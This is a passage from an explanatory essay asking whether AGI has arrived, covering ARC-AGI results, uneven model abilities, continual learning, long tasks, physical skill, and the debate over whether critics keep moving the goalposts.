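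Whether these models learn as *efficiently* as people depends on what we count. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* counts moves, and by that measure Astra beat the median person on most levels. But the 99.9% run cost about $19,000, and the move count excludes the enormous amount of text the model learned from beforehand, though people also bring years of experience, including a childhood spent handling objects. The benchmark also tests only games on a grid, which don't cover "any skill".

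Chollet has also suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. In December 2025, ARC Prize said we did "Not yet" have AGI. Its next benchmark, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can create new ideas instead of applying known ones. If most people can't do the new tasks either, a machine's failure won't count against it by Chollet's standard.

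### Why uneven ability matters

Researchers call a system's abilities "jagged" if it does very well at some tasks but fails at others that people find easy. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, but it scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3's simple-looking games. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol completed all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

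Uneven abilities are a problem for any definition that relies on two tests, because a machine that can converse and program may still be unable to remember yesterday's meeting or find its way around a supermarket.

In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe demonstrated the problem using a program that took IQ tests. The program, a student project of about 960 lines of code, recognised a few common types of question. Given 3, 5, 9, 17 and 33, for example, it could find the pattern (double the last number and subtract one) and answer 65. For questions about missing prefixes and suffixes, it used a list of 25,143 words. It scored above the human average of 100 on some tests, although it could do nothing else.

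Similarly, in 2025 a network with only 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 45% on the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark. The network is about 58,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B and can't hold a conversation.

Language models are much broader than these programs, and their abilities tend to be correlated. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Where there was enough data to compare two benchmarks reliably, models that did better on one tended to do better on the other. For 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with the 40% to 60% typical of human intelligence tests. This seems to contradict the claim that abilities are less closely linked in machines.

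But the samples were small, and newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, which alone makes scores rise together. The pattern has also weakened. On a set of four benchmarks, the factor's share fell from 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for those released since September 2024, though the 64% figure comes from only four models.

A correlation also doesn't show whether a model matches people. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on coding and 0, 5 and 10 on memory, on scales where 100 is the human level. The correlation is perfect, but the best model is close to human level in coding and far below it in memory. Good coding is therefore a reason to expect good mathematics from a language model, but a much weaker reason to expect human-level ability at something the benchmarks don't measure, such as learning a job.

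### Continual learning

Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skill from experience after training, as an employee does. It is the ability on which *A Definition of AGI* gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero. The paper's sample tasks, such as recalling the name of someone met yesterday or applying a format agreed on earlier in the week, are easy for people.

Developers mostly work around the problem by giving a model a long text to read at the start of each session or letting it write notes. The ARC-AGI-3 agent in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) tries a few moves at a time to test its ideas about a game's rules. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts to files, which it can consult after its earlier reasoning is no longer available. The agent scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training on the test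 games.

In late 2026, agents can learn an unfamiliar game within hours and save what they learn as written notes. It isn't clear how far this method extends. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that relying on long texts fails for work that builds on days or weeks of experience. An agent might also need to work out which of its thousands of notes matter today, while an experienced employee often knows what matters without looking anything up.

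People use notebooks too, so it would be unreasonable to require all learning to happen inside the model. If an agent with notes improved at a job over six months as much as a new employee does, it would hardly matter where its memories were stored. No published study seems to have shown an agent doing this yet.

Nearly every healthy adult can learn a job over several months. Defenders of the view that AGI is here often reply to critics that many people would fail their tests too, but that reply is weak when the test is learning new work. People with severe amnesia are an exception, since some can reason and converse well but can't form lasting new memories. We don't conclude that they have no general intelligence. But few of them could take up an unfamiliar job, and a machine with the same limitation would fail any definition that requires it to learn new work.

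### Long tasks and physical skill

Small risks of error add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. With 99.9% reliability per step, its chance is about 90%. It can succeed more often than this if it notices and corrects its mistakes, as people do.

In his 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd wrote that AI was worse than almost all humans at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. He also wrote that the leading models couldn't beat a children's Pokémon game, but soon afterwards, in July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed. Agents can now complete coding tasks that would take a person many hours, yet none of the models Epoch AI tried on its own staff's work met the standard it expects of an employee.

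Many people would also fail at long professional projects, particularly outside their own field, so a low score on Agents' Last Exam doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. Getting the bathroom painted is a fairer test because most adults could eventually manage it, even if the job ran late and cost too much.

Definitions differ on whether AGI needs physical skill. The coffee test, Barnett's model car task and Gubrud's original definition require it. Morris and colleagues and *A Definition of AGI* leave it out. OpenAI's charter is ambiguous because much valuable work is physical. Morris and colleagues suspected that OpenAI didn't mean to include such work, since it had closed its robotics division in 2021.

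By late 2026, language models had controlled robots in experiments, but none is known to have assembled the car or passed the coffee test in an unfamiliar house. This is a serious shortfall for any definition based on paid work, since nursing, building and cooking require hands, but much less serious for definitions based on intelligence. People who lose the use of their bodies can still think.

### Views that AGI had not arrived

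The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 basically met OpenAI's definition of AGI. At the start of January 2026, Ajeya Cotra replied in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that we don't "have AGI already", because the model couldn't do some useful things that people do, such as run a profitable vending machine. She didn't think better instructions or tools would be enough to change that. Agents still lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory.

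Cotra thought the word "AGI" was hardly worth arguing about and proposed a clearer milestone: a population of AI systems, with their robots, factories and power plants, that could keep making copies of itself if every human died. Cotra thought this might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Someone can therefore deny that AGI has arrived and still expect enormous changes soon.

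Todd, writing when GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were current, also answered "no". He accepted that the models were impressively general but thought calling them AGI made the term less useful as a warning. If AGI is already here and life is much the same, people may conclude that AGI is unimportant.

Todd also cited Google DeepMind's leaders. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in early 2026 that AGI "could arrive in 5 years", which implies that it hadn't arrived yet. Shane Legg, a co-founder, co-wrote the 2023 paper on levels of AGI, which rated the chatbots of the day as "Emerging". Todd reports that a 2025 update still put AI below "Competent".

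All these judgements predate GPT-6 Astra and the mathematical results of autumn 2026. The objections about games and puzzles now mostly no longer apply, and the objection about long tasks has weakened. Cotra's point about learning on the job has held up best.

### Did the critics move the goalposts?

Some people think the critics keep changing the definition. The journalist Deni Ellis Béchard wrote in Scientific American that a friend thought most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. Béchard also cited the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that whenever machines acquire an ability that once seemed uniquely human, we stop regarding it as a sign of real intelligence. Chess is the standard example. GPT-4.5 also drew little attention when it passed the Turing test in 2025.

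In December 2025, two participants in an online discussion argued about what AGI had meant around 2010. One said that people then would have recognised current models as AGI, and that the definition had since changed. This participant saw generality as the essential quality, as in someone who can play chess, talk about it, get bored and change the subject to philosophy. They said a system that outperformed almost any randomly chosen person at specialists' tasks would already have counted as weakly superhuman.

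The other participant didn't remember any agreed definition that anyone could test. The closest was a system that could learn to do any job a human can, and language models hadn't met that standard.

The older texts support the second participant on the main point. In 2007 Goertzel and Pennachin admitted that general intelligence was "not a fully well-defined term". Their loose description includes solving varied problems in varied contexts, as the first participant would expect, but also some self-understanding and autonomous self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems the system didn't know about when it was created. In 1997 Gubrud had required AGI to replace people in almost any industrial or military work, and Nilsson proposed his employment test in 2005. People were therefore asking for learning and a wide range of work before any language model could hold a decent conversation.

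The first participant's view has some support too, because MIRI's 2013 list of definitions included a 30-minute Turing test. Some people did take conversation seriously as a threshold, although the list ended with the employment test. The second participant's standard of "any job" is also stricter than Nilsson's "most of the tasks".

Some recent tests require much more than an ordinary person can do. On 30 December 2024 the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They described four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert-level and four as pushing the limits of the most proficient humans. An AI system therefore has to do at least two of the hardest four to reach eight. The tasks include writing Pulitzer-calibre books, making Nobel-calibre discoveries and writing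 reliably bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines.

Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. They don't require an AGI to succeed at everything on their list, and it would be unfair to do so. They also published the list in advance, which makes it harder for either side to change the standard after seeing the results.

It is sometimes fair to replace a test after a machine passes it. Nobody thinks that Sanghi and Dowe's program was generally intelligent, and it was reasonable to reject its IQ score as proof after learning how the program worked. The charge of moving the goalposts is stronger when the new requirement appears only after a machine has met the old one, and when most people couldn't meet the new one. The charge applies to anyone who now insists on Nobel-calibre discoveries, but not to those who ask whether a machine can learn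 a new job.
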